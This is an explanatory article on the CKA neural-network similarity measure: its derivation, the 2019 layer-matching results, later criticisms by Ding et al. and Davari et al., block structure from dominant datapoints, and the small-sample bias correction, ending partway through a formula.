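# Simon Kornblith's CKA similarity measure: criticisms, refinements and the debate over what such measures capture

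## What does CKA measure, and why was it proposed?

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is a score for how similarly two neural networks, or two layers of one network, represent the same inputs. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two representations have the same geometry up to rotation and overall scale. The formula comes from earlier research on kernel methods in machine learning. Simon Kornblith of Google Brain, with Mohammad Norouzi, Honglak Lee and Geoffrey Hinton, applied it to comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). CKA became one of the most widely used measures for such comparisons, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), and it later drew serious criticism.

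Kornblith and his coauthors wanted to know whether two networks with the same design learn similar things when trained from different random starting weights. They also wanted to know which layers correspond across different designs, and how much the training data matters. Comparing accuracy can't answer these questions, because two networks may reach the same accuracy in different ways.

### Networks whose neurons do not correspond

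A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. Each neuron produces one number per input, called its activation, so a neuron in a network shown 50 images produces 50 numbers (Raghu, 2017, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA*). The activations of all the neurons in a layer form a table with one row per image and one column per neuron. This table is the layer's representation of those images.

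Comparing two such tables column by column fails because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried to match the neurons instead. They trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random weights, with accuracies all between 58.6% and 58.9%, and paired each neuron in one network with the most correlated neuron in another. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. They suggested that one possible reason for the poor matches is that a network might spread its information about faces over six neurons where another uses five, which leaves one neuron without a match.

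If information is spread over groups of neurons like this, it makes more sense to compare directions than single neurons. Each input corresponds to a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and the points usually spread much further in some directions than in others. The direction of greatest spread is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance and can combine the activity of many neurons.

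CKA was meant to improve on measures that already worked with directions. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of neurons in each network that correlates most strongly with its counterpart in the other over the inputs. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The score is the average correlation, which counts every direction equally even though most may be noise. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, found that 25 well-chosen directions in a layer of 512 neurons gave nearly the accuracy of the whole layer. Their method, SVCCA, first discards the smallest principal components, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then runs CCA on the rest. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*,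 proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which keeps all the directions but gives more weight to those that account for more of the layer's activity.

### Building the score

CKA avoids matching neurons altogether. It compares the relations between inputs in one network with the relations between the same inputs in the other.

The two representations, $X$ and $Y$, each have one row for each of the same $n$ inputs and one column for each neuron, so they may have different numbers of columns. We first centre them by subtracting each column's mean, which turns every activation into a deviation from that neuron's average. We then take the dot product of every pair of rows in $X$. This gives an $n \times n$ table, $XX^T$, in which an entry is large and positive when two inputs push the layer away from its average in the same direction. Doing the same for $Y$ gives a table with the same size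 and row order, however many neurons each layer has.

Neuroscientists had been doing this for years for a similar reason, since nobody can pair the neurons of a human with those of a monkey. The review *Representational maps in the brain* describes work that compared the two species using tables of dissimilarities between each species' responses to different images. In *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis*, Williams (2025) showed that linear CKA equals the version of the neuroscientists' method that uses squared Euclidean distances and centring.

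To compare the tables, multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. A short identity gives the same total from the neurons' side:

$$\langle \mathrm{vec}(XX^T), \mathrm{vec}(YY^T)\rangle = \|Y^TX\|_F^2$$

The right-hand side is the sum of squared dot products between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other. Divided by $(n-1)^2$, this total is the linear form of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC grows when the activations grow, so the last step is to normalise it:

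$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^TX\|_F^2}{\|X^TX\|_F\,\|Y^TY\|_F}$$

This is linear CKA. It equals the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables when each is written as one long vector, as *SOTAlign* (2026) proves.

Suppose networks A and B, with two neurons each, process two pictures of dogs and one of a truck. In A, the first neuron's centred activations are 1, 1 and −2, and the second's are all 0. In B, the first neuron's are all 0, and the second's are 3, 3 and −6. Comparing each neuron in A with its counterpart in B would show no similarity, but B's table of dot products between pictures is A's multiplied by nine, so CKA is 1.

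Real comparisons score between 0 and 1. Google's *Demo code for "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited"* (2019) generates random activations for 100 inputs and 10 neurons, then adds equally strong noise to create a second representation. Linear CKA between the two is 0.558, a little above the 0.5 that unlimited data would give, because the ordinary estimate is biased upwards in small samples.

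The word "kernel" in the name refers to the rule for scoring a pair of inputs. The dot product is the simplest kernel. The main alternative is the radial basis function, or RBF, kernel

$$k(x_i,x_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is near 1 for inputs that lie close together and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls. With a small bandwidth only near neighbours matter, so the score reflects local structure and not the overall shape of the cloud, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. The 2019 authors set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, found that the two kernels mostly gave similar results, and used the linear one by default. So does nearly everyone else, according to *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025).

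### Which differences should not count?

Every similarity measure is unaffected by some changes to a representation. Linear CKA stays the same when the cloud of points is rotated, reflected or uniformly scaled. Reordering the neurons is a special case of these changes, so it doesn't affect the score either. But stretching the cloud along one direction and squeezing it along another changes the score. CCA, by contrast, stays the same under any invertible linear map, including this kind of stretching.

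Raghu and colleagues made a good argument for the permissive choice. If you multiply a layer's activations by an invertible matrix $A$ and the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$, the two changes cancel and the network's output stays the same. They argued that a similarity measure should therefore ignore such changes.

One of Kornblith and colleagues' two replies is a theorem. Suppose a score $s$ is unchanged when its first argument is multiplied by any invertible matrix. If $X$ and $Y$ are $n \times p$ representations of rank $n$, which requires at least as many neurons ($p$) as inputs ($n$), then $s(X,Z) = s(Y,Z)$ for every $Z$.

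Because $X$ has $n$ linearly independent rows, you can add $p-n$ further rows to make an invertible square matrix $X'$. Extending $Y$ in the same way gives $Y'$, and the matrix $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ then satisfies $XA = Y$. Some invertible linear map therefore turns any such representation into any other, so a score that is unchanged by these maps must be the same for every pair. CCA is one such score, so it would give two unrelated networks the same score as a network compared with itself.

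This situation is common in image models. A convolutional layer with 16 channels over a 32-by-32 image has 16,384 activations, more than the 10,000 images in the test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Using more images would help, but some layers have more neurons than the training set has examples, and it would be odd for a similarity measure to need more data than training the model did.

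Their other reply is that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Stretching a representation therefore changes how the layers after it learn, while rotating it does not, at least when the starting weights favour no direction. The large principal components are also similar in networks trained from different random weights, which suggests that their size is part of what the networks have in common.

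The theorem is beyond dispute, but it applies only when there are at least as many neurons as inputs. The strength of the argument from training depends more on what a researcher wants to know. A researcher has reason to disregard stretching when asking what information the next layer could extract, but not when asking how a network has arranged its inputs.

### The layer-matching test

To show that the choice matters in practice, Kornblith and his coauthors devised a test. They trained ten convolutional networks (CNNs) of ten layers each on CIFAR-10, identical except for their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked which layer of another had the highest similarity to it. The correct match is the layer in the same position. They excluded the output layer, which left nine candidates, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

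They repeated the test on the encoders of ten Transformers trained to translate English into German. The Transformer is the design behind modern language models. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, and the last column below gives a range because the activations can come from any of four points within each sublayer.

| Measure | CNN layers matched | Transformer sublayers matched |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
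| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 of the median distance | 99.1% | 89.1–98.1% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6% | 70.5–76.5% |
| Linear regression of one layer on the other | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| SVCCA, best variant on the CNNs | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |

The gap is very large on the CNNs, where PWCCA did no better than guessing. Linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without the final normalising division, matched only 22.2% of layers, so normalising matters too.

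In the less often remembered Transformer results, every measure passed the test, and linear CKA scored lower than both plain CCA and PWCCA at three of the four points. Layer width may explain much of the difference from the CNN results. The Transformer's layers all have the same width and the test used 75,804 word tokens, whereas the CNN's layers vary greatly in size and the widest come much closer to the number of images. So the evidence that CKA beats the older measures is strong for convolutional networks but weak for Transformers.

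Kornblith and his colleagues also used CKA to diagnose problems in networks. An 18-layer version of their network reached 94.8% accuracy, but a 66-layer version reached only 91.3%. CKA showed that more than half of the deeper network's layers were very similar to its last layer, suggesting that the later layers added little. Consistent with this, the accuracy of linear probes (simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations) stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

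### Large components dominate

Why does linear CKA behave so differently from CCA? Write both in terms of principal components and the reason is plain. Let $\lambda_X^i$ be the variance of the $i$-th component of $X$, and let $u_X^i$ be the pattern of that component across the inputs, scaled to length one. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

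Each term in the sum measures how much a component of one network overlaps with a component of the other, weighted by the product of their variances. Without the variances, the sum divided by the number of components in the smaller representation is the mean squared correlation of CCA. Because the variances are multiplied, a shared component with ten times the variance of another in both networks counts a hundred times as much.

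If a representation has four principal components with variances 100, 10, 10 and 10, and we compare it with a copy that keeps only the first, the numerator of CKA is $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{100^2 + 3 \times 10^2} \times 100 \approx 10{,}149$. CKA is about 0.985, although the copy has lost three of the four components and 23% of the variance. If the copy instead keeps the three small components and drops the large one, CKA falls to about 0.17. CCA equals 1 in both cases. Whether 0.985 is the right answer depends on what the three small components were for, which the formula does not take into account.

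The 2019 paper acknowledges such limits in its conclusion, which calls measuring similarity between representations an "ill-defined" problem because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a score should focus on. It leaves open whether another kernel would work better than the linear and RBF ones, and whether a different weighting of the components would suit certain purposes. The abstract of a lecture by Kornblith (2021), *Understanding neural networks from a representational perspective*, presented CKA more confidently, as a measure that addresses the challenges of comparing networks.

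Another result in the 2019 paper affects how to interpret a high CKA score. Kornblith and his coauthors trained two CIFAR-10 networks from different random weights and compared their similarity tables component by component. The tables agreed well on the largest components but not on the smaller ones. In the penultimate layer, which has 64 neurons, the networks shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

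## Does a CKA score track what a network does?

Researchers can test whether losing small components matters, as in the four-component example, by looking at functional behaviour, meaning what a network does or what a linear probe can do with one of its layers. For example, they can measure how accurately the network or probe sorts film reviews into good and bad. Researchers who compared CKA scores with behaviour found that CKA can stay high while behaviour gets much worse, and can drop almost to 0 while behaviour stays the same.

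### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, applied the statistical ideas of sensitivity and specificity to similarity measures. A sensitive measure responds to changes that affect a network's functional behaviour, and a specific one ignores changes that don't. A measure needs both properties, because one that gave a large distance for every pair of networks would never miss a change but would be useless.

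They first tested specificity on BERT base, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons each. Two copies of BERT that differ only in their random seed, and so in their starting weights, should behave much alike, so a good measure should place their corresponding layers close together. PWCCA instead placed layer 7 of one copy further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did well, placing the other copy's layer 7 closer than the first copy's own layers 4 and 10.

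PWCCA passed the layer-matching test on Transformers in 2019, but that doesn't contradict this result. The test compared each layer only with the layers of another network, so it couldn't measure how large the gap between the networks was to begin with.

### Deleting components from BERT

To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative film reviews. The probe scored 80% on the full layer, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a deletion as detectable once the distance between the original and reduced layers exceeded the average distance between layers from two random seeds.

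| Measure | Components gone before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

With 97% of the components gone, only about 23 of 768 remain. The variance-weighted formula explains why CKA reacts so late. If a copy keeps the $k$ largest components of a representation with variances $\lambda_i$, each of them matches itself perfectly, and the formula reduces to

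$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le k} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}$$

Because the variances are squared, the small components contribute almost nothing to the sum. Each deletion lowers CKA, but the total drop stays smaller than the difference between two seeds until many components are gone. The 97% figure therefore depends on using that difference as the threshold, as well as on CKA, and a smaller threshold would have given a lower figure.

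The orthogonal Procrustes distance in the table is an old statistical method that the 2019 paper left to its appendix. It rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains. For two centred representations, the squared distance is

$$d(X,Y) = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|Y^TX\|_*$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If we first scale both representations to length one, the result lies between 0 and 2. The numerator of CKA uses the same matrix, $Y^TX$, but adds up the squares of its singular values. Large components therefore dominate the Procrustes distance less: a shared component with ten times the variance of another counts ten times as much, not a hundred.

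The squared Procrustes distance between the original and a copy with deleted components is $2 - 2\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the share of variance the copy keeps. In the four-component example, the copy keeps 100 of 130 units of variance, so the squared distance is about 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 2. The CKA distance, 1 minus CKA, is about 0.015 on a scale of 0 to 1. As a share of its range, the squared Procrustes distance is roughly eight times as large.

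### How well do the measures predict behaviour?

Results from a single layer and a single probe could mislead, so Ding and colleagues built a set of benchmarks. For each benchmark, they collected representations that differed in some respect, such as layer depth, and used the one with the highest accuracy as the reference. They then checked whether representations further from the reference also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between distance and accuracy difference. It is 1 when the two orderings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

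| What varied | Behaviour | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth | Probe on question answering (QNLI) | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer depth | Probe on film reviews (SST-2) | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe on film reviews (SST-2) | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym stress test | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
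| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical stress test | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |

CKA scored highest when layer depth varied but was clearly behind when components were removed. Averages over the language tasks were close, at 0.580 for Procrustes, 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. On image networks, CKA tracked depth slightly better than Procrustes, scoring 0.507 against 0.485 on one probe and 0.372 against 0.363 on another. The argument for Procrustes is that it always scored close to the best measure, whereas CKA and PWCCA each had a serious weakness.

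The most interesting row is HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes models which judge by shared words instead of meaning. The 100 BERT models differ only in their fine-tuning seed and score about the same on ordinary test data, yet their accuracy on HANS ranges from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures detected some of this difference using only activations on ordinary sentences. CKA's average combines very different results across layers. Its correlation was 0.658 at layer 7, the highest of any measure, but only 0.192 at layer 12, where PWCCA's was 0.574.

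This result also complicates the idea of specificity, because the 2019 layer-matching test and the comparison of BERT copies both treat differences between seeds as noise. Some of those differences affected behaviour on HANS, and a measure that ignored them all would have missed that effect.

Every measure failed the stress tests, so switching from CKA to Procrustes would not have helped. None reached a correlation of 0.25 on antonyms or numbers, and both CKA and Procrustes scored about 0.06 for image networks on corrupted pictures. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little between the models, or that variation is harder to account for when it comes from two kinds of seed at once.

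### Are the small components noise?

Kornblith and colleagues favoured large components partly because networks trained from different seeds share them. They added that these components mostly determine the distances between inputs, which methods such as style transfer (repainting one picture in the manner of another) rely on. PWCCA's trouble with seeds fits this argument. Ding and colleagues think random starting weights add noise mainly to unimportant components, which the CCA measures may weight too heavily.

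But the BERT probe lost 17 points of accuracy before CKA changed by more than the gap between seeds. So a component's size predicts fairly well whether two networks share it, but much less well whether a task needs it.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) later reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, they started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. On one dataset, CKA came close to 1 while a decoder still could not read the monkey's task from the artificial data as well as from the real recordings. In a simplified two-component example, maximising Procrustes similarity captured the smaller component early, while maximising CKA captured it only at very high scores. For the dataset they examined, they also found that high Procrustes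 similarity guarantees high CKA, but not the reverse. These results show that CKA can be high even when task information is less decodable, but because they come from optimised noise, they do not show how often this happens in trained networks.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 91 pairs of trained language models on reasoning problems. CKA averaged 0.906 where the two models gave the same answer and 0.951 where they gave different answers. Higher CKA therefore did not go with agreement in answers, though the two averages come from different problems, and hard problems may produce similar activations for other reasons. CKA was generally higher on harder problems, but in mathematics it was 0.76 on the hard problems and 0.89 on the easy ones. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that two-layer linear networks can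 have similar representations without computing similar functions, and vice versa.

### Moving some of the points

CKA can also fall when nothing relevant to the task has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved this for a simple operation. Take a centred representation $X$ and make a copy in which a group $S$ of the inputs stays in place, while all the others move a distance $c$ in the same direction. As $c$ grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

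$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\cdot\;\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,\|x\|^2}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of inputs in $S$. The fraction $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is 1 if half the inputs stay and close to 0 if very few do. The middle fraction is the squared distance of the group's average position, $\bar{x}_S$, from the centre, divided by that of a typical single input. It is small when the group is a random mix, because the average of a random mix lies near the centre. The term under the square root is the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the representation uses. It is 1 if a single component holds all the variance and 25 if 25 components share it equally.

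Once the move is large enough, it becomes the copy's first principal component, whatever its direction. CKA then compares the whole of the original with only the split between points that were moved and points that weren't.

Suppose only one input out of 10,000 moves. Centring removes any shift common to all the points, so either group can be called $S$, and we can set $\rho$ to 1/10,000. If the input began at a typical distance from the centre, the middle fraction is 1. With an effective dimension of 25, the square root is 5. CKA therefore tends to 5/9,999, or about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 points keep exactly the same positions relative to one another.

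The point has to move a long way, which the limit doesn't show. If it moves in a direction in which the other points don't vary, CKA falls to one half only when the point is about 59 times as far from the centre as a typical input. With 1,000 inputs, it needs to be only about 19 times as far.

A much smaller shift can lower CKA if it moves a large group of points. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two 1,000-dimensional cubes with a narrow gap between them, then shifted one cube in a random direction. Every point kept its neighbours and the cubes stayed separate, but CKA soon fell below 0.2. With these dimensions, the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. CKA with an RBF kernel did no better when the bandwidth was half the median distance or the full median distance. At 0.2 times the median, the shift had no effect on the score. But that bandwidth did much worse than wider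 ones in the 2019 layer-matching test, and Davari and colleagues think it captures only very local and possibly trivial relationships.

They repeated the exercise on the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, moving a whole class of images without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped quickly to 0, but a single linear classifier still classified both versions with over 90% accuracy.

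A classifier with the same boundaries works equally well on both versions, and the shift would not affect the network's next layer if that layer's weights were at right angles to the shift. But one class is now far from the others instead of beside them, and someone who wants to know how a network arranges its inputs would want a measure to reflect that. The low score misleads only readers who take it to mean that the networks behave differently.

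### CKA maps made to order

In those experiments Davari and colleagues edited the activations by hand. They also trained networks to produce CKA values they had chosen. They targeted the CKA map, a grid of the scores between every pair of layers, which researchers often use to compare network designs. They took a trained network and trained it further to bring its map closer to a chosen pattern while keeping its original outputs. Whenever accuracy on held-out images fell too far, the procedure gave more weight to preserving the outputs.

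The table shows the resulting accuracy on CIFAR-10. The RBF bandwidth is 0.8 times the median distance. The vision Transformer applies the Transformer design to images.

| Target for the map | CNN, linear CKA | CNN, RBF CKA | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| First and last layers similar | 85.4% | 85.5% | 88.3% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
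| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% | 84.3% | 85.2% |

Davari and colleagues could raise or lower the linear CKA scores between all layers of the convolutional network while losing only about half a percentage point of accuracy. They also produced maps of the scores that resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracy never below 85.3%. Average accuracy on corrupted images, which the networks never saw in training, stayed between 65.5% and 66.0%, compared with 66.0% for the original network. The tests on corrupted images and the training on the original network's outputs strengthen the evidence that behaviour stayed the same, which would be weak if it rested on accuracy alone.

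The manipulation sometimes lowered accuracy more. Making all layers dissimilar lowered it by 3.5 points in the vision Transformer, and by 4.2 points in the convolutional network when CKA used an RBF kernel with a bandwidth of 0.4. Some similarity between layers seems hard to remove without harming the network, at least in a short round of extra training.

When Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers were all similar, they saw that part of one class had moved far away from everything else. This is the manipulation that the theorem describes, and the network learned it without being explicitly trained to do so.

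These maps weaken any claim about what layers do that rests only on a high CKA score. The 2019 diagnosis of the 66-layer network still stands, but it would be much less secure without the linear probes that also supported it.

### How often does this happen in ordinary training?

A network trained so that its CKA map looks like a goblin is no evidence about networks in general. Davari and colleagues accept that some of the shifts they studied may never occur in many applications, and write, "It is not our intention to cast doubts over linear CKA". They recommend using several measures together, including Procrustes, and taking particular care with networks whose training is unknown, such as models downloaded from the internet.

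Davari and colleagues gave earlier versions of this work harsher titles. A first workshop version was called *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity in Deep Learning*, and a second, at a workshop on machine learning safety, was called *Deceiving the CKA Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. By the time they presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2023, "inadequacy" had become "reliability". The title became milder even though the case had become stronger, with a theorem that the first version's abstract doesn't mention. The milder title is more accurate, since the results show that CKA can mislead, not that it usually does.

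Still, large outliers do arise without anyone planting them. Davari and colleagues point to image networks in which a few dominant datapoints produce high CKA between many layers. Researchers have since found many possible outliers of this kind in language models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes enormous activations that occur at very few tokens (the words or word fragments a model reads). According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the activations of the first token in a text grow abruptly at one layer and then point in almost the same direction regardless of the text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) identifies these activations as the main reason the middle layers compress their representations into few dimensions.

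Very large activations can dominate the principal components. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activation in Qwen2.5-1.5B was around 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of models with such large activations, one or two components account for 50 to 90% of the variance. Models whose activations grow gradually need hundreds of components to reach that share.

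In a token-by-token comparison of two such models, the first tokens form a small group far from the rest, as in the theorem. CKA will be high if both models have this group and low if only one does, however well or badly the other tokens agree. Leaving out the first token avoids this particular problem.

Some researchers now take precautions. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how typing errors and other damage to a text spread through language models. Citing Davari and colleagues, they removed the five columns with the highest variance before computing CKA, and they treated the score as one diagnostic among several. Removing columns works when a few neurons carry the outliers, but it would miss a shift of the same size spread over hundreds of neurons. Such a shift would lower CKA just as much, because rotating a representation doesn't change the score.

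## How did Kornblith's later work and others refine CKA?

CKA has trouble with extreme inputs, and its ordinary estimate is also too high when a researcher has few inputs. Kornblith worked on both problems in two papers with Thao Nguyen and Maithra Raghu, though neither is a reply to the critics. The first appeared in October 2020, before either critique. The second appeared in February 2022, after Ding and colleagues had published theirs, and it cites neither them nor Davari and colleagues. Both papers concern a pattern that kept appearing in CKA maps.

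### Blocks in the CKA maps

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, compared ResNet image classifiers of different sizes. ResNets have shortcut connections that carry activations past a few layers and add them back in. Of the networks trained on CIFAR-10, the deepest had 164 layers and the widest had ten times the usual number of channels. In small networks, a map of CKA between pairs of layers looked like a checkerboard, because layers just after a shortcut resemble one another more than they resemble the layers in between. In deep or wide networks, the map contained a large bright square, which the researchers named the block structure, where a long run of consecutive layers all had very high CKA with one another.

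Whether a network developed blocks depended on its size relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the training set, smaller networks developed them too.

The variance-weighted formula explains the blocks, because the first principal component held most of the variance in these layers. As its share approaches 1, the other terms approach 0 and CKA approaches $\langle u_X^1, u_Y^1\rangle^2$, the squared cosine between the two layers' first components. The score then depends on a single direction in each layer. Removing that direction before computing CKA nearly erased the blocks.

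Other tests suggested that the layers in a block were redundant. Linear probes improved little from one end of a block to the other, and deleting layers from the middle of the network hardly changed its accuracy. Every large network had a block, but CKA between the blocks of networks trained from different seeds was low. This was puzzling because a component that strong ought to reflect something in the data, and the data were the same for every network.

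### Dominant datapoints

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, measured how far each test image lay along the first principal component. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. The same few images, which the researchers called dominant datapoints, stood out in every layer of a block, so the layers' first components matched.

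The dominant images in each network shared a simple feature, their background color. It was blue in one ResNet with 164 layers (ResNet-164), white in another that differed only in its seed, and clear pink in a network for classifying tissue scans. The blocks differed between seeds because different images dominated them.

To check that the background was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues made plain images by repeating the top-left pixel of a dominant image. Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs had, while plain white ones produced much smaller activations. The second network showed the reverse pattern.

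When they left out the most dominant 10% of images and recomputed the maps, the blocks disappeared in all three ResNet-164 runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

Very few images are needed to do this. In one batch of 128 test images, only two were dominant in a ResNet-164. If two such images lie in the same direction, ten times as far from the centre as a typical image, they account for about 60% of the variance. If 25 other components share the remaining 40% equally, the first component still supplies 98% of the sum of squared variances, which is the quantity that matters for CKA.

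Changing the kernel altered the maps but didn't solve the problem. The linear kernel gave the strongest blocks. A cosine kernel, which ignores how large the activations are, still separated the dominant images from the rest because their activations point in a different direction. An RBF kernel treated each dominant image as far from every other image, including the other dominant ones. Removing the dominant images eliminated the large blocks under every kernel. The wide and deep networks' maps then differed between kernels only about as much as a small network's did.

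### A real property or an artefact?

The blocks could also be trained away. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective whenever the first component of a layer held more than 20% of its variance. The blocks disappeared, and accuracy did not suffer:

| Network and training data | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 164 layers, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| 38 layers, ten times the width, CIFAR-10 | 95.7% | 95.9% |
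| 218 layers, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 74.1% | 75.1% |
| 56 layers, 6% of CIFAR-10 | 77.8% | 79.2% |

They warn that the penalty may have improved accuracy in some other way. The gains therefore don't prove that blocks are harmful, but they do show that large networks don't need them.

CKA certainly revealed a real property of these networks. Some of them react to a plain blue picture with enormous activations, which researchers discovered by following up on the CKA maps. The blocks in the maps also appeared under the unbiased estimate described below, so they weren't a small-sample effect.

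However, for at least 90% of the images, the layers' representations were not as similar as a bright square suggests. The probes and deletions do suggest that the extra layers add little to accuracy, but a network can rearrange its images from layer to layer without making them easier to classify. So CKA gave a good warning that something unusual was going on but a poor description of how the layers treat a typical image, which only became clear from examining the images themselves.

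The low scores between seeds should be read with the same caution. In 2020 the block representations looked unique to each network, but part of that uniqueness depended on which background colour a network had happened to pick up. Networks trained with the penalty resembled one another more. Representations can also keep changing after the map has stabilised. In a ResNet-110, the map changed little after the 20th of 300 passes through the training data, but the dominant images kept changing for much longer.

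### Why small samples inflate the score

Ordinary CKA rises when neurons outnumber inputs, even if the two representations are unrelated. The cause is the diagonal of each table of dot products, which holds each input's dot product with itself. These entries are sums of squares, so they grow in proportion to the number of neurons. The dot product of two unrelated inputs grows only with the square root of that number, because its positive and negative terms mostly cancel.

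Suppose two representations of the same 100 inputs each consist of 10,000 independent random features with variance 1. Each representation's table of similarities between inputs then has 100 diagonal entries near 10,000 and 9,900 other entries of around 100 in size with random signs. When we multiply the two tables entry by entry and add the results, the diagonals contribute $100 \times 10^8 = 10^{10}$ and the rest roughly cancels. The denominator uses the sum of squares within each table, which is about $10^{10} + 9{,}900 \times 10^4 \approx 1.01 \times 10^{10}$, so CKA is about 0.99 even though both representations are random.

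Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random features, with $n$ inputs and $p_1$ and $p_2$ features:

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \left(1+\frac{n+1}{p_1}\right)^{-1/2}\left(1+\frac{n+1}{p_2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

When both sides have $p$ features, this reduces to $p/(p+n+1)$, which again gives 10,000/10,101, or 0.99. With 16,384 features, as in the convolutional layer mentioned earlier, unrelated random features would score 0.62 even on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Real layers are less affected because their neurons are correlated, so their variance is concentrated in fewer dimensions.

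Linear CKA equals the RV coefficient, a statistic from 1976. Biologists who used it on data with many more measurements than samples ran into the same inflation.

### The unbiased estimate

The remedy is to leave out the diagonal. Let $K = XX^T$ and $L = YY^T$, and let $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{L}$ be the same tables with zeros on the diagonal. The unbiased estimate of HSIC, which Nguyen and colleagues used in 2020, is

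$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left(\mathrm{tr}(\tilde{K}\tilde{L}) + \frac{\mathbf{1}^T\tilde{K}\mathbf{1}\,\mathbf{1}^T\tilde{L}\mathbf{1}}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\mathbf{1}^T\tilde{K}\tilde{L}\mathbf{1}\right)$$

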